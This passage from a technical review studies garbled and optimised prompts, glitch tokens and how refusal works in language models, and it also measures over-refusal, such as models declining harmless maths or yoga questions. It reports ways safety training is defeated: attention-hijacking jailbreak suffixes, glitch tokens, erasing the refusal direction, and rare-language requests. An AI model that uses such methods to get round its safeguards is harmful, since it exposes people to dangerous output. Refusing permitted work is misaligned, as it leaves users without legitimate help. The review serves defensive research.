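| Empty | 51.6% | 58.2% | 63.1% |
| Random tokens | 49.9% | 52.6% | 62.7% |

Models trained on the garbled instructions did almost as well as those trained on the originals. But the two smaller models also did fairly well with no instructions, since the answers alone teach a model a lot about how to reply, so the instructions could add little. Llama-3-70B provides the clearest evidence, because the original instructions gave it a 13-point advantage over empty ones, and the garbled instructions preserved nearly all of it.

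Models can also get better at reading garbled text with training. Four models averaged 31.8% on new garbled arithmetic problems after training on garbled problems, compared with 20.6% after training on the original, ungarbled versions.

The strings are less strange than they look, because they keep many of the original words. Barring the search from using those words made the results much worse, so the model seems to get most of the meaning from ordinary words, despite the disorder and noise. The search also struggled with long questions.

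### What optimised prompts are made of

A string can also produce the right behaviour without preserving a sentence's meaning. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for prompts that a model continues the same way it continues a natural prompt. They used 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, plus a very small one they trained on children's stories. The small model's vocabulary was made up of whole words, which made it easier to see what the search had chosen.

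The researchers removed each token from the prompt in turn and measured how much the model's continuations changed. One token usually had far more influence than the rest. This token was most often a punctuation mark, typically at the end of the prompt, where the model makes its prediction. Nouns were the most common type of token overall.

Natural prompts can also depend heavily on one token, although the dependence was more extreme for the optimised prompt in this example. For a natural sentence about a boy playing in the grass, removing the full stop had an effect of 14.8 on the researchers' scale, and removing the boy's name had an effect of 7.7. In the optimised version, removing the full stop again had the largest effect, at 16.2, and the next largest effect was 2.8.

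A clearer difference is that optimised prompts contain rarer tokens. The researchers could check this for the two models whose training text they had. They suggest the search selects rare tokens more often because models have learned them less well, which may give the search a stronger signal.

Optimised prompts also produce different activations from natural ones. Simple probes could tell the two apart with high accuracy, even using only a few activations. The same kind of probe was close to chance at separating natural prompts from randomly generated ones. If that result is reliable, the probes were detecting something specific to the optimisation, not just that the prompts were nonsense.

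Melamed and colleagues then compared the predictions the model would make for each pair of prompts if it stopped at a given layer. In instruction-tuned models, the predictions were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and came together again in the last few. The final agreement is expected because the search selected prompts for their matching outputs. The earlier divergence is more informative because it suggests that the model can reach the same prediction by a different internal route.

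A company that hosts a model could use that difference. Melamed and colleagues propose monitoring the middle layers with a classifier that flags a suspicious prompt before the model finishes processing it. They did not test larger models or strings from other search methods.

### Irrelevant and gibberish instructions

In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) asked whether a system message unrelated to the task can change a model's performance. Their search produced messages about subjects such as secret archives or rituals. They rejected any that contained words from the test's subject, but every message still told the model to answer the question and to format the last line in a certain way.

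With irrelevant messages, Qwen3.5-27B averaged 73.2% across seven benchmarks, compared with 68.0% with prompts that another method had optimised for each benchmark and 60.1% with the best general-purpose prompt. Three smaller models did slightly worse with the irrelevant messages than with the best alternative.

The researchers then replaced most of each message with gibberish, keeping a little readable English and the formatting rule. They tested these messages only on GPQA, a set of difficult four-option science questions. The table gives the percentage correct:

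| Model | Best general-purpose prompt | Irrelevant message | Gibberish message |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 36.7 | 32.2 | 29.3 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0 | 31.9 | 29.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 34.4 | 33.3 | 35.6 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 41.1 | 54.4 | 55.2 |

(For Llama and OLMo, the paper's own comparison with gibberish uses lower baselines of 28.9% and 25.6%, although its main results include the higher scores shown here.)

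Only the largest model clearly benefited. The scores suggest that the test had 90 questions, so differences of a few percentage points mean little. Gibberish worked as well as a readable but irrelevant message, so the message's story probably didn't raise the score. The instructions that both versions kept are a more likely cause. Batorski and colleagues leave the internal mechanism open.

In another of their experiments, OLMo-3-7B scored 89.7% on GSM8K with a message found for that benchmark, but 14.2% with one found for multiple-choice medical questions. The medical message probably included an instruction to end with an option letter, which would be wrong on GSM8K, where the answers are numbers. The researchers conclude that such messages transfer poorly between tasks, but part of the failure may come from this formatting rule.

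Gibberish was much worse than readable text at producing a specific behaviour. The researchers also searched for messages that would make a model choose option A whatever the question. The best readable messages made Qwen3.5-27B choose A 99.7% of the time, compared with 56.7% for gibberish. The search encouraged readable messages that hinted at option A, such as "the initial path is the only path", so the model was apparently responding to what the words meant.

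Another search was for messages that led to wrong answers. With gibberish, the three smaller models were wrong 76% to 83% of the time, but random guessing would be wrong 75% of the time. The messages could therefore have worked mainly by keeping the models from using what they knew, rather than by steering them toward wrong answers.

### Recovered meaning or accidents of the internals

A nonsensical string may work because the model recovers real meaning from it, using the same mechanisms that handle typos and jumbled notes. Or it may work because of quirks in the model's internals, such as poorly learned tokens or an attention head that responds too strongly to a particular character.

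Whether a machine-written string has recoverable meaning depends partly on what the search rewarded. Duan and colleagues selected strings from which models could reconstruct a sentence, so we should expect those strings to have some. Melamed and colleagues selected strings for matching continuations, which a string could produce whether or not it had recoverable meaning. A search that rewards only a model's compliance gives even less reason to expect strings that make sense.

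A string that works through its meaning should also work on models that weren't used in the search, while one that exploits an accident may work only on the model it was made for. The strings from Duan and colleagues worked on other models, even GPT-4o, which is some evidence that the models recovered their meaning. But models trained on similar text may share some accidents, so transfer alone can't prove this. The stronger evidence is that the strings worked much less well without the original words.

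At least one kind of attack fits the second explanation better. In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025), Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif found that some optimised suffixes override refusal by dominating the last positions before the answer. Reducing this dominance at least halved the suffixes' success.

The two explanations call for different defences. If a model recovers a harmful request from garbled text, it has the information it needs to refuse, and safety training on garbled requests might help it do so. If a suffix interferes with the model's internals, the request may already be readable, so improving the model's ability to read garbled text won't help, and the developer has to limit the interference.

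## Glitch tokens: vocabulary entries the model barely learned

A tokenizer can turn a string into a single token that rarely appeared in the model's training data. Researchers call such a token a glitch token if the model can't handle it normally. This is the opposite problem from an unusual split, which cuts a word into pieces that the model has learned well.

Glitch tokens exist because developers build the tokenizer before they train the model, and often use different text for each. Byte-pair encoding gives a string its own token if the string is frequent enough in the tokenizer's sample, even if every copy comes from one place. In *Fishing for Magikarp*, Land and Bartolo (2024) traced several long tokens in StarCoder2, a code model, to a single document that demonstrated long variable names. If the model's training data contain few such documents, the token's embedding gets almost no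 training. Byte-pair encoding also keeps the shorter pieces it merges into longer tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the username " TheNitromeFan" and also " TheNitrome", which rarely occurs without "Fan" after it.

Models that share a tokenizer can have very different numbers of under-trained tokens, depending on how closely their training data matches the tokenizer's. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on the same collection of text as its tokenizer, and Land and Bartolo confirmed only 10 severely under-trained tokens in it. They confirmed 178 in OLMo v1.7, which uses the same tokenizer but different training data. They also confirmed 67 in GPT-2 XL and 200 in GPT-J, a model from another developer that reused GPT-2's tokenizer.

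### Tokens that GPT-3 could not repeat

Rumbelow and Watkins found these tokens in January 2023 while studying how GPT-2 and GPT-J arrange their vocabularies. As they describe in *SolidGoldMagikarp II*, they grouped tokens with similar embeddings and looked up the token closest to the centre of each group. The same odd strings, including " SolidGoldMagikarp" and "EStreamFrame", kept turning up regardless of what the other tokens in the group meant.

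Glitch tokens turned up as nearest neighbours of many other tokens because they lay close to the average of all 50,257 embeddings. In GPT-J, the mean distance from that average was 1.00, but " SolidGoldMagikarp" was only 0.06 away. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a point near the centre tends to be among the nearest neighbours of almost every other point.

Rumbelow and Watkins then asked a version of GPT-3 to repeat the strings, using twelve wordings of the request. It usually failed. When asked to repeat "GoldMagikarp", it once answered "You said 'slaught'." Other replies were evasive, such as "You are not authorized to access this information." They estimated that about 15% of many thousands of replies contained " newcom", a fragment of "newcomer" with no apparent connection to the request.

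The text around the string was ordinary English, so an attention head could still have found the right position to copy from. If it did, the model must have failed either to read the token there or to write it out. Early explanations disagreed about which step failed.

### When the output geometry rules a token out

One explanation starts from the tokens' central position. In the last step, the model scores each token by multiplying its final vector h with that token's output vector e:

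logit of token i = h · eᵢ

Suppose the output vector e₀ is a weighted average of other tokens' output vectors, with positive weights a₁ to aₙ that add up to 1. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits:

h · e₀ = a₁(h · e₁) + … + aₙ(h · eₙ)

An average can't be larger than the largest number in it, so apart from exact ties, some other token always scores higher, whatever the final vector is. Geometrically, e₀ lies inside the convex hull of the other vectors. On a plane, the hull is the shape a rubber band would make if stretched around all the points.

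For example, place tokens A, B and C at (4, 1), (1, 4) and (1, 1), and put G at their average, (2, 2). The table gives their logits for four final vectors:

| Final vector | A | B | C | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| (1, 1) | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| (−1, −1) | −5 | −5 | −2 | −4 |

G comes second or third each time, and no other final vector would rank it first. If G were at (4, 4), outside the triangle, it would score 8 for the final vector (1, 1) and rank first by a wide margin.

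The argument applies only when the model always writes the most probable token, as GPT-3 was set to do in these experiments. With random sampling, the model would still write G about 15% of the time in the third row. The argument also rules out only the single token, since a model could still write the string " SolidGoldMagikarp" in smaller pieces.

Being near the centre doesn't prove that a token is inside the hull. In a test with three million random final vectors, 510 of GPT-J's tokens never scored highest, including 85 of the 133 strangest ones. But the 510 also included most single digits, letters and punctuation marks, which language models often write, so failing to score highest on random vectors is poor evidence that a token can't do so in actual use. GPT-J also adds a learned constant to each token's score, so even a token inside the hull could score highest.

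### When training never taught the model to copy a token

The other explanation is that the model may never have learned useful embeddings for these tokens. Many models keep the embeddings for reading tokens in one table and the output vectors for scoring them in another. In these models, prediction errors never change the embedding of a token that doesn't appear in the training text. The embedding stays at its random starting value, or shrinks towards zero if the developers use weight decay, a common technique that steadily reduces a model's weights.

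Training does change the token's output vector. At every step, the model gives each vocabulary entry some probability of coming next, and training lowers the probability of the wrong entries. This happens every time for a token that is never the correct next one, so the model learns never to output it but doesn't learn how to interpret it as input.

Copying a token requires both reading it as input and producing it as output, because an induction head relies on a learned link from the token's embedding to its logit. Nothing in training reinforces this link for a token that never occurs. The head can therefore still trigger and attend to the right position, but promote the wrong token or none in particular.

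GPT-2 complicates this account because it uses the same table of vectors to read input tokens and to score output tokens. Training adjusted a glitch token's vector many times, but only to keep the token's output score low. The vector's position may therefore reflect how the model avoids writing the token more than how it reads it. Models with separate tables may arrange such tokens differently, so findings about GPT-2's geometry may not apply to them. Rumbelow and Watkins couldn't check this for GPT-3 because its embeddings were not public.

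### Evidence on reading and writing

GPT2-xl, the largest GPT-2 model, offers some support for the geometric explanation. Its odd tokens tend to lie as far as possible from the centre, where they are less likely to be inside the hull. Rumbelow and Watkins showed three models examples of strings being repeated, then gave them 85 odd tokens and 100 nonsense strings:

| Model | Position of odd tokens | Odd tokens repeated | Nonsense strings repeated |
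|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-small | Near the centre | 21% | 89% |
| GPT2-xl | Far from the centre | 51% | 94% |
| GPT-J | Near the centre | 20% | 100% |

GPT2-xl did much better on the odd tokens, as the geometric explanation predicts. But it still failed on about half of them, so something else must also go wrong. The three models differ in size and training, and Rumbelow and Watkins suggest that different starting values could explain where the tokens ended up.

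GPT-3's answers suggest that it had trouble reading some of these tokens. When asked to repeat "龍喚士", it could answer with " Dragonbound", another string from the list of odd tokens. When asked to repeat " Dragonbound", it always answered "Deity". GPT-3 could therefore write " Dragonbound", as one token or several, but not when the request contained that token.

Two further tests would separate the explanations more clearly. The first, which requires public weights, is to search for a final vector that ranks a given token first. Standard linear programming software can do this. If such a vector exists, geometry doesn't rule the token out, though the model may still never produce that vector. The second is to ask questions that contain the token but whose answers don't. If the model has trouble only with writing the token, it should answer these normally.

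*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) reports results of the second kind for a much broader class of tokens. In its example, a model asked about "fortawesome" described a game about building forts. When the name was written as "fort awesome", the model gave a relevant answer about an icon library. Across five models, only 43.7% of answers about names containing a glitch token were relevant. Replacing the token with smaller ones that spelled the same text raised this to 69.3%. The replacement changed only the input, not the output vectors, so the improvement must have come from better reading. Poor reading is therefore a large part of the problem, but a token could also be hard to write.

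In *GlitchCleaner*, Fan, Li and Li (2026) looked for where glitch tokens and normal tokens diverge inside the model. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, the activations differed most in the feed-forward blocks of the later layers and much less in the output of the attention heads. This doesn't show where the difference starts, since the embeddings already differ before the first layer.

### Finding barely trained tokens

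Prompting a model with every vocabulary entry takes time, so Land and Bartolo first screen the vocabulary using the model's weights. They set aside tokens that an ordinary prompt can't test. Some are fragments of a character's byte encoding, and others are unreachable, meaning the tokenizer never produces them from any text.

The screening depends on whether the model has one table or two:

- **Separate tables.** They measure the length of each input embedding, because weight decay leaves unused embeddings close to zero.
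- **One shared table.** They start with entries that are known to be unused, such as reserved placeholders, and average their vectors. Training has pushed all unused tokens in a similar direction, so other vectors that point the same way are suspicious.

For a shared table, the suspicion score is the cosine distance, where u is the average vector of the unused tokens:

distance of token i = 1 − (eᵢ · u) / (‖eᵢ‖ ‖u‖)

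A distance of 0 means the two vectors point in the same direction, and a distance of 1 means they are at right angles.

Land and Bartolo then prompt the model with the most suspicious 2% of tokens, using repetitive text that makes a normal token very likely to come next. They confirm a token as under-trained if its probability stays below 1% on every prompt.

OLMo was useful for checking the method because its developers had counted how often each token appeared in training. Both embedding length and the distance score correlated closely with these counts, even for common tokens. When Land and Bartolo prompted the model with nearly the whole vocabulary, they confirmed 191 glitch tokens. They had found 175 by prompting it with only the top 2%, so the screening missed few.

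The weights of commercial models are usually secret, but their tokenizers may be public. Land and Bartolo used known tokenizers to guess which strings models would mishandle, then asked the models to repeat them. OpenAI's models before GPT-4o failed on many of the strings, and Claude 2.1 failed on some. None of the strings caused failures in Claude 3, which appears to have a different tokenizer. For newer models such as GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, Tang and colleagues cite reports on internet forums. These reports show that users still notice such failures, but not how common the failures are.

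Small embeddings don't identify every token that a model fails to repeat. *GlitchMiner* (Wu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) instead searches for tokens that produce high entropy when the model has to repeat them, meaning that the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Among 2,000 candidates in the chat version of Llama-2-7B, this search found 532 glitch tokens, while Land and Bartolo's simpler screening found 186 under the same test. On Qwen2.5-7B, however, the screening found slightly more, 1,893 against 1,839.

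### How the count depends on the test

Land and Bartolo typically found that 0.1% to 1% of a vocabulary's tokens were severely under-trained. Tang and colleagues report far higher rates of glitch tokens, including 17.17% for Llama-3.1-8B and 11.86% for Qwen3.8-27B, but they use a much broader definition. They ask the model to repeat each token, spell it and count its characters, and call it a glitch token if the model fails at least one of the three tasks.

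The table shows how much the count depends on the test. The Llama 3 column combines versions 3 and 3.1, which have the same vocabulary size, and the counts mix base and chat models.

| What makes a token count as a glitch | Llama 2, 7B | Llama 3, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability stays below 1% on every repetitive prompt | 20 | 556 |
| Model fails to repeat it on all three prompts | At least 532 | At least 1,164 |
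| Model fails to repeat it on one prompt | 4,743 | 11,733 |
| Model fails to repeat, spell or measure it | – | 22,026 |

The first row comes from Land and Bartolo and the second from Wu and colleagues. In the third row, the Llama 2 figure comes from Fan and colleagues and the Llama 3 figure from Tang and colleagues. The last row also comes from Tang and colleagues.

Counting characters is a questionable test for a glitch token, because a model may not have learned how many characters a token contains even if it otherwise handles the word well. Tang and colleagues reply that at least 80% of each vocabulary passes the test, so failures are mostly specific to particular tokens. But some usable tokens could still fail.

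Removing the counting test lowers the rate to 12.9% for Llama-3.1-8B and 9.5% for Qwen3.8-27B. With only the repetition test, the rates are 9.1% and 6.8%. Even then, the count for Llama is about ten times the minimum that Wu and colleagues found. Part of the difference may come from scoring, because Tang and colleagues require an exact match in the model's written reply to a single prompt. They also include byte fragments, which the other researchers leave out.

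The 17.17% rate therefore measures how often a model mishandles a vocabulary entry in some way, not how much of its vocabulary it barely learned. The stricter tests are better evidence of barely learned entries, although they miss tokens that fail only in certain contexts.

### Repair by re-splitting

Many of these failures can be fixed without changing the model, because models tolerate unusual splits fairly well. The simplest approach is to delete the tokenizer rule that creates a glitch token, so that the model receives its string in smaller pieces. Tang and colleagues tried this on Llama-3.1-8B. It fixed 36.8% of the glitch tokens but broke 9.7% of the normal ones, so the total share of failing tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%.

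Removing a glitch token can break a normal one, because the tokenizer builds longer tokens from shorter ones. In Qwen's vocabulary, "rastructure" is a glitch token, but the tokenizer also needs it to build the normal token "Infrastructure". Without the merge rule that produces "rastructure", the tokenizer splits "Infrastructure" into three pieces, and the model fails the tests on that word.

GlitchPatch changes the tokenizer's output without modifying the tokenizer. For each glitch token, it searches for ways to spell the same text with normal tokens and tests up to eight promising candidates on the model. If the best one passes a separate set of checks, GlitchPatch stores it in a table. Whenever the glitch token appears in an input, GlitchPatch replaces it with the stored tokens. Across ten models, this repaired 85.10% of glitch tokens on average and reduced the share of failing tokens from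 14.88% to 2.27%.

In the three models where Tang and colleagues compared methods, GlitchPatch, which chooses a split for each token separately, repaired 85% to 89% of glitch tokens. Splitting every glitch token into characters or bytes repaired at most 54%. Some tokens have no alternative spelling, including 5% of the glitch tokens in Qwen3.8-27B.

Part of this success may have little to do with under-training. Zheng and colleagues found that finer splits help a model count letters even in ordinary words, so re-splitting could also improve spelling and counting for well-learned tokens. But this can't explain most of the result, because GlitchPatch still repaired 82.2% of the tokens that failed the repetition test.

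The paper also reports no regressions, meaning that no normal token became a glitch token. This follows from the design, because the table contains only glitch tokens, so the model receives every normal token as before. Some answers can still get worse. On four standard benchmarks, the replacement affected 489 questions, correcting five wrong answers but making two right answers wrong.

A developer has to rebuild the table whenever the model's weights change. Rebuilding it took between 22 minutes and about two hours on eight graphics processors. The table covers only the input, so it can't help if the model has trouble writing a token.

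### A safety test without a control

Tang and colleagues also tested whether glitch tokens make a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. For each of three models, they wrote 1,000 harmful prompts and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each. Another language model judged the replies, and it agreed with human judges on 93% of a sample of 100. The table gives the percentage of unsafe replies:

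| Model | Original | After GlitchPatch |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1 | 4.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3 | 4.1 |
| Average | 23.4 | 6.1 |

Both columns use the same text, so the difference must come from how the model receives the glitch token. This is good evidence that the split affects safety. But the researchers did not run the same requests without a glitch token, so the normal rate of unsafe replies is unknown.

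If these models give unsafe replies to about 6% of the plain requests, glitch tokens cause most of the failures and the repair restores normal behaviour. If the normal rate is closer to 23%, glitch tokens make little difference, and the re-split strings make the models more cautious than usual. A second control, with an ordinary, irrelevant word in place of the glitch token, would show whether any odd insertion has the same effect. Until someone runs both controls, the 23.4% can't count as the rate at which glitch tokens defeat safety training.

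An earlier paper by much of the same group, *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026), reports a far larger effect. Editing the embeddings of the glitch tokens cut the average unsafe rate from 96.36% to 2.87%. The large gap between the two papers' starting rates suggests that the result depends heavily on which tokens and prompts the researchers choose. An attacker can also choose them, so an average over random tokens may understate the danger.

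The earlier paper also found that glitch tokens cause unsafe output across models with different tokenizers. Under-training can't easily explain this, because a string that is one barely trained token in one model may be split into several common tokens in another. If the attack still works there, the cause may be the unusual text or the wording of the prompt, and repairing the embedding in one model would not stop the attack on the others.

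## Refusal: what sets it off and where it fails to fire

A model that gives an unsafe reply to a harmful request containing a glitch token may have failed to detect the harm, or detected it and still not refused. The reply alone doesn't show which happened, so researchers examine the activations that come before it. They have found an internal signal that triggers refusal. A model over-refuses when a harmless request produces this signal, and fails to refuse when a harmful request produces too little of it.

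### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, compared the activations of 13 open chat models on harmful and harmless requests. They used 128 requests of each kind and recorded the residual stream at the template tokens between the user's request and the reply. The refusal direction r is the difference between the two averages:

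r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Chat models normally refuse nearly all the harmful requests and answer the harmless ones, so r points from answered requests towards refused ones. Each layer and token position gives a different r, and the researchers kept the one that controlled refusal best on a separate set of requests.

For a two-dimensional example, suppose the average activation is (5, 4) on refused requests and (1, 1) on answered ones. Then r is (4, 3), which has a length of 5. The score of an activation x is how far it points along r:

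score = (x · r) / ‖r‖ = (4x₁ + 3x₂) / 5

If the model refuses whenever the score is above 4, adding r has these effects:

| Request | Activation | Score | Activation plus r | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average refused request | (5, 4) | 6.4 | (9, 7) | 11.4 |
| Average answered request | (1, 1) | 1.4 | (5, 4) | 6.4 |
| A question about yoga | (1, 2) | 2.0 | (5, 5) | 7.0 |
| A harmful request in a rare language | (3, 1) | 3.0 | (7, 4) | 8.0 |

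Without r added, the model would answer the last request, although that request scores higher than a typical harmless one. Adding r raises every score by 5, so the model refuses everything, including the yoga question.

Arditi and colleagues saw the same effect in real models. Gemma 7B normally lists the benefits of yoga when asked, but with the direction r added, it declined because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful". When the researchers erased r from the models' activations, the models answered harmful requests that they normally refuse, so r is part of what causes a refusal.

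The direction r could represent "this request is harmful", "decline this request" or a mixture of both. These experiments don't show which, because harm and refusal almost always occur together in the requests that define r.

### Recognising harm without refusing

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, studied the requests that models get wrong: harmful ones that they answer and harmless ones that they refuse. At the last token of the user's request, the activations resembled those on other requests of the same kind, harmful or harmless. A few template tokens later, at the end of the whole prompt, they resembled those on other requests that the model handled the same way, by answering or refusing. A model can therefore represent a request as harmless and still refuse it, or as harmful and still answer it.

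Averages taken at the earlier position give a separate harm direction. Adding this direction also makes a model refuse, so the researchers needed a test to distinguish it from the refusal direction. They appended a question such as "Could this user prompt cause harm?" to a harmless request and told the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction usually left it at "No".

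The change to "Certainly" is more informative than the unchanged "No". Zhao and colleagues think the refusal direction may work mainly by making the words models use to refuse more likely. Because "No" is a negative reply, the direction could favour it regardless of how harmful the model assessed the request to be. The unchanged answer is therefore only weak evidence that the model's assessment stayed the same.

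Adding the harm direction doesn't always have this effect. In *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026), it reversed 33% of answers in Qwen2.5-14B and 23% in Llama-3.1-8B. The paper also covers what refusal depends on in four models. Refusal depended on harm in OLMo and GPT-OSS, although the evidence for GPT-OSS is only a correlation. In a third model, it depended on moral content more broadly, and the results for the fourth fitted either description. Refusal may therefore have a different trigger in each model, even if the replies look alike.

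The relationship between the two directions also changes from layer to layer. *HARC* (2026) found that they are closely aligned in the middle layers of Llama-3.1-8B and diverge most in the late ones. An input could then carry a strong harm signal into the late layers without a matching refusal signal. Zhao and colleagues found something similar in some jailbreaks, which reduced the refusal signal much more than the harm signal. (The optimised suffixes that dominate the last positions before the answer may be another case.)

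### Eleven kinds of refusal

Models also decline requests that are incomplete, that need abilities they lack, or that treat them as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma-2-9B, pairs of these directions typically had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they were related but clearly distinct.

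Adding any one of these directions still made the models refuse more, and it affected harmless requests as much as harmful ones. At the main strength tested, every direction made Gemma refuse at least 92% of both kinds, which would hide most differences between the two refusal rates. But the rates also rose together at lower strengths. The directions differed mostly in the wording they produced. The direction for requests that treat the model as human led to replies stressing that it isn't, while the one for incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

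To find out why the different directions all raise refusals, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time. All the kinds of refusal shared a small core of features, and each kind also had some of its own. Adding any of the directions activates the shared core, which would explain their common effect.

Removing a direction had more specific effects. Without the safety direction, safety refusals largely disappeared, but the models still declined roughly 30% to 50% of the requests that were incomplete, beyond their abilities or addressed to them as if they were human. Tom Wollschläger and colleagues had already found in 2025 that several independent directions can each control refusal. A single direction is therefore enough to cause a refusal, but it doesn't capture the whole mechanism.

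### Harmless wording that triggers refusal

Developers often teach refusal by training a model on harmful requests paired with refusals. These requests also contain harmless wording, which the model can learn to associate with refusing. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) calls this wording a refusal trigger.

In one example from Xue and colleagues, the harmful request asks how to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal sensitive documents from an office. They had GPT-4o remove the harmful parts, leaving a request to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally and securely. GPT-4o then wrote three more versions, each further from the original. The last asks only how to obtain documents safely in an office.

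The researchers then gave safety training to a version of Llama-3-8B that rarely refused anything. One model trained only on harmful requests with refusals. The other also trained on ordinary instructions with helpful answers, and the training objective gave the harmful examples a weight of 0.2 and the ordinary ones 0.8. The table gives the percentage of harmless rewritten requests that each model refused:

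| Version of the request | Before training | Harmful data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful parts removed | 3.63 | 100.00 | 71.37 |
| Same content, new wording | 3.23 | 100.00 | 70.56 |
| One detail dropped | 3.21 | 99.60 | 64.26 |
| Several details dropped | 2.01 | 96.39 | 45.38 |

With mixed data, refusals fell from 71.37% to 45.38% as the wording moved away from the training example. With harmful data only, the model refused almost everything, so the wording made little difference.

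The rewritten requests also became vaguer, which could itself affect refusals. This complicates a second experiment with Llama-2-7B, which refused 22% of the closest versions and 3% of the most distant ones even before the extra training. The Llama 3 result is more convincing because that model originally refused less than 4% of every version.

### Two sets of harmless examples

If harmless wording becomes tied to refusal, developers could train the model to answer harmless requests that use the same wording. Xue and colleagues compared 248 such matched examples with about 22,000 instructions from Alpaca, a general-purpose public dataset. These are the results for the Llama 3 model:

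| Test | Before training | Generic examples | Matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths problems refused | 0% | 95.75% | 0.99% |
| Database tasks refused | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| General questions refused | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests that look harmful refused | 16.8% | 99.9% | 59.2% |
| Harmful requests answered | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

(The last row comes from SorryBench, a collection of 450 requests that a model should refuse.)

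The matched examples removed nearly all the refusals of maths problems, but the model answered harmful requests slightly more often. It still refused most of the harmless requests that look harmful.

Similar wording does not easily explain the maths result, because a grade-school word problem has little in common with a request to rob a filing cabinet. Xue and colleagues suggest that the improvement is largest where words such as "inject" and "drop" are risky in one context and routine in another, but that explanation fits database tasks much better than maths.

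A more likely explanation is that generic examples let the model tell the two groups apart without recognising harm. If the harmful requests and the Alpaca instructions differ in style, the model can refuse based on style alone. A maths problem resembles neither group, and the learned rule may happen to make the model refuse it. Matched examples make this shortcut less useful because they share the harmful requests' style and differ mainly in not asking for harm. If this explanation is right, whether a model refuses inputs far from its safety-training data depends partly on which harmless examples the developer chose.

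The training method also matters. When Xue and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for suitable responses, the model trained on generic examples refused no maths problems. It still refused 98% of the harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 57% for the model trained on matched examples. But the drawback of matched examples was larger than before, as the model answered 25% of the harmful requests rather than 8%.

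All of these models have 7 or 8 billion parameters, so larger models may behave differently. The researchers identified refusals by keywords such as "Sorry, I cannot". This method would miss refusals worded differently and would count an answer that begins with an apology as a refusal. Such errors are unlikely to explain a drop from 96% to 1%, but the smaller differences are less certain.

### Harmless tasks on disturbing text

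Over-refusal can also occur when a harmless task involves disturbing text, such as rating the sentiment of "How to kill a person?" or translating a sentence about poison. Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, tested whether such refusals are just the normal response to harm, triggered at the wrong time.

In Llama-3.1-8B, wrongly refusing harmless requests (over-refusal) seems to rely only partly on the mechanism for refusing harmful ones. The over-refusal direction varied between tasks, and its average had a cosine of 0.41 with the direction for refusing harmful requests. The activations on a wrongly refused translation request were close to those on translation requests that the model answered, and further from those on harmful requests.

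To test causation, the researchers suppressed the direction for harmful requests. Over-refusals fell from 55% to 25%, but correct refusals fell even more, from 65% to 20%. Weakening refusal in general is therefore a poor way to reduce over-refusal. Another intervention, adapted to each task, eliminated the over-refusals but also cut correct refusals to 30%, less than half the original rate.

The paper's main analysis included only 48 over-refusals, all from translation and sentiment tasks. With so few, random variation in the averages could lower the cosine, so the true overlap may be larger than 0.41. That figure is also at the low end of the typical range that Joad and colleagues found between different kinds of refusal, so the two papers' measurements are compatible, although one paper emphasises the similarities between refusals and the other the differences.

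### One direction across many languages

A trigger condition that depends on the wording of the safety-training data can also be too narrow, so that a model answers a harmful request because it comes in a language that was rare in that data. To measure this, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, machine-translated 572 harmful English requests into 13 other languages. The table gives the percentage that each model complied with in five of the languages:

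| Language | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.9 | 9.6 | 0.4 |
| German | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.4 |
| Thai | 10.0 | 21.0 | 4.5 |
| Korean | 29.2 | 23.4 | 7.9 |
| Yoruba | 82.9 | 74.0 | 56.6 |

Despite these differences, the refusal directions for different languages were roughly parallel. Removing the direction computed from German, Chinese or Thai requests eliminated most refusals in the other languages too. Conversely, adding the English direction to Gemma-2-9B reduced compliance to 0% in most languages. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusal works in much the same way in all "safety-aligned" languages, meaning those in which a model reliably refuses harmful requests.

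The averages used to compute the directions exclude harmful requests that the model was unlikely to refuse. The parallel directions therefore show that refusals in different languages look alike inside the model, but not that the model will refuse a harmful request in each language.

Wang and colleagues attribute the remaining failures to a weak separation between harmful and harmless requests. In English, the two kinds of request produce activations that form distinct groups. In other languages the groups are closer together, and the harmful requests that models answer tend to fall between them. When the researchers shifted the activations on these requests towards those on refused ones, the models refused nearly all of them. This is consistent with a refusal mechanism that still works in these languages but that these requests narrowly failed to trigger.

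But the separation score doesn't predict where refusal fails. In Llama-3.1-8B it is 0.50 for English, 0.22 for German and 0.32 for Yoruba. German has the lowest score, yet the model complies with only 3.5% of harmful requests in German, compared with 82.9% in Yoruba. Refusal may depend less on how far apart the harmful and harmless groups are than on whether the harmful group lies far enough along the refusal direction.

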